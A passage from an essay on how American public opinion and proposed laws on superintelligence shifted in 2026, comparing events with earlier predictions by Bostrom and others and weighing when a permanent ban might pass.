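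Judging by the polls, public worry may have risen a little, but the proposals changed much more. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked for a pause of at least six months, and critics called this extreme. In 2026 a senator about to become a committee chairman wanted a permanent ban with long prison sentences, and employees of leading AI companies endorsed his bill. By then some Americans had moved a long way towards a ban while their president had moved the other way, whereas Bostrom had imagined society as a herd moving in one direction.

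He had also feared that stigma would silence anyone who defended AI, but that had not happened by December. Trump praised superintelligence in front of the world's governments, and Bezos advertised his new model to the public. Sanders himself said he was not a Luddite and that AI and robotics could benefit humanity with proper oversight. Miller had imagined researchers quitting because their families and landlords rejected them, but Scholz and Cerón Uribe criticised the race to superintelligence while still working for companies in it.

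A different three-year projection would look worse from Bostrom's point of view. Most of the movement towards a ban in 2026 came after the Hugging Face attack in July, and within five months Congress had a bill and voters had passed dozens of local restrictions. Anyone who extended that pace for three more years would predict a ban by the end of 2029. But that prediction would rest on five months of evidence, compared with Bostrom's year, and those months were full of unusual events. Sanders warned that recent disruptions to banking, air travel and email might be the beginning of catastrophic breakdowns, while the administration said they were not major coordinated cyberattacks. More accidents that clearly involved AI would probably make voters less patient, while a quiet year might return their attention to electricity bills.

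Laws also change suddenly, after elections or disasters, so a steady trend in opinion is a poor guide to when a ban might pass. Possible presidential candidates were already publishing plans for AI in September 2026. If one who favours Sanders's bill wins in 2028 with a friendly Congress, the largest obstacle to a permanent ban could disappear at once, even if public opinion has hardly changed.
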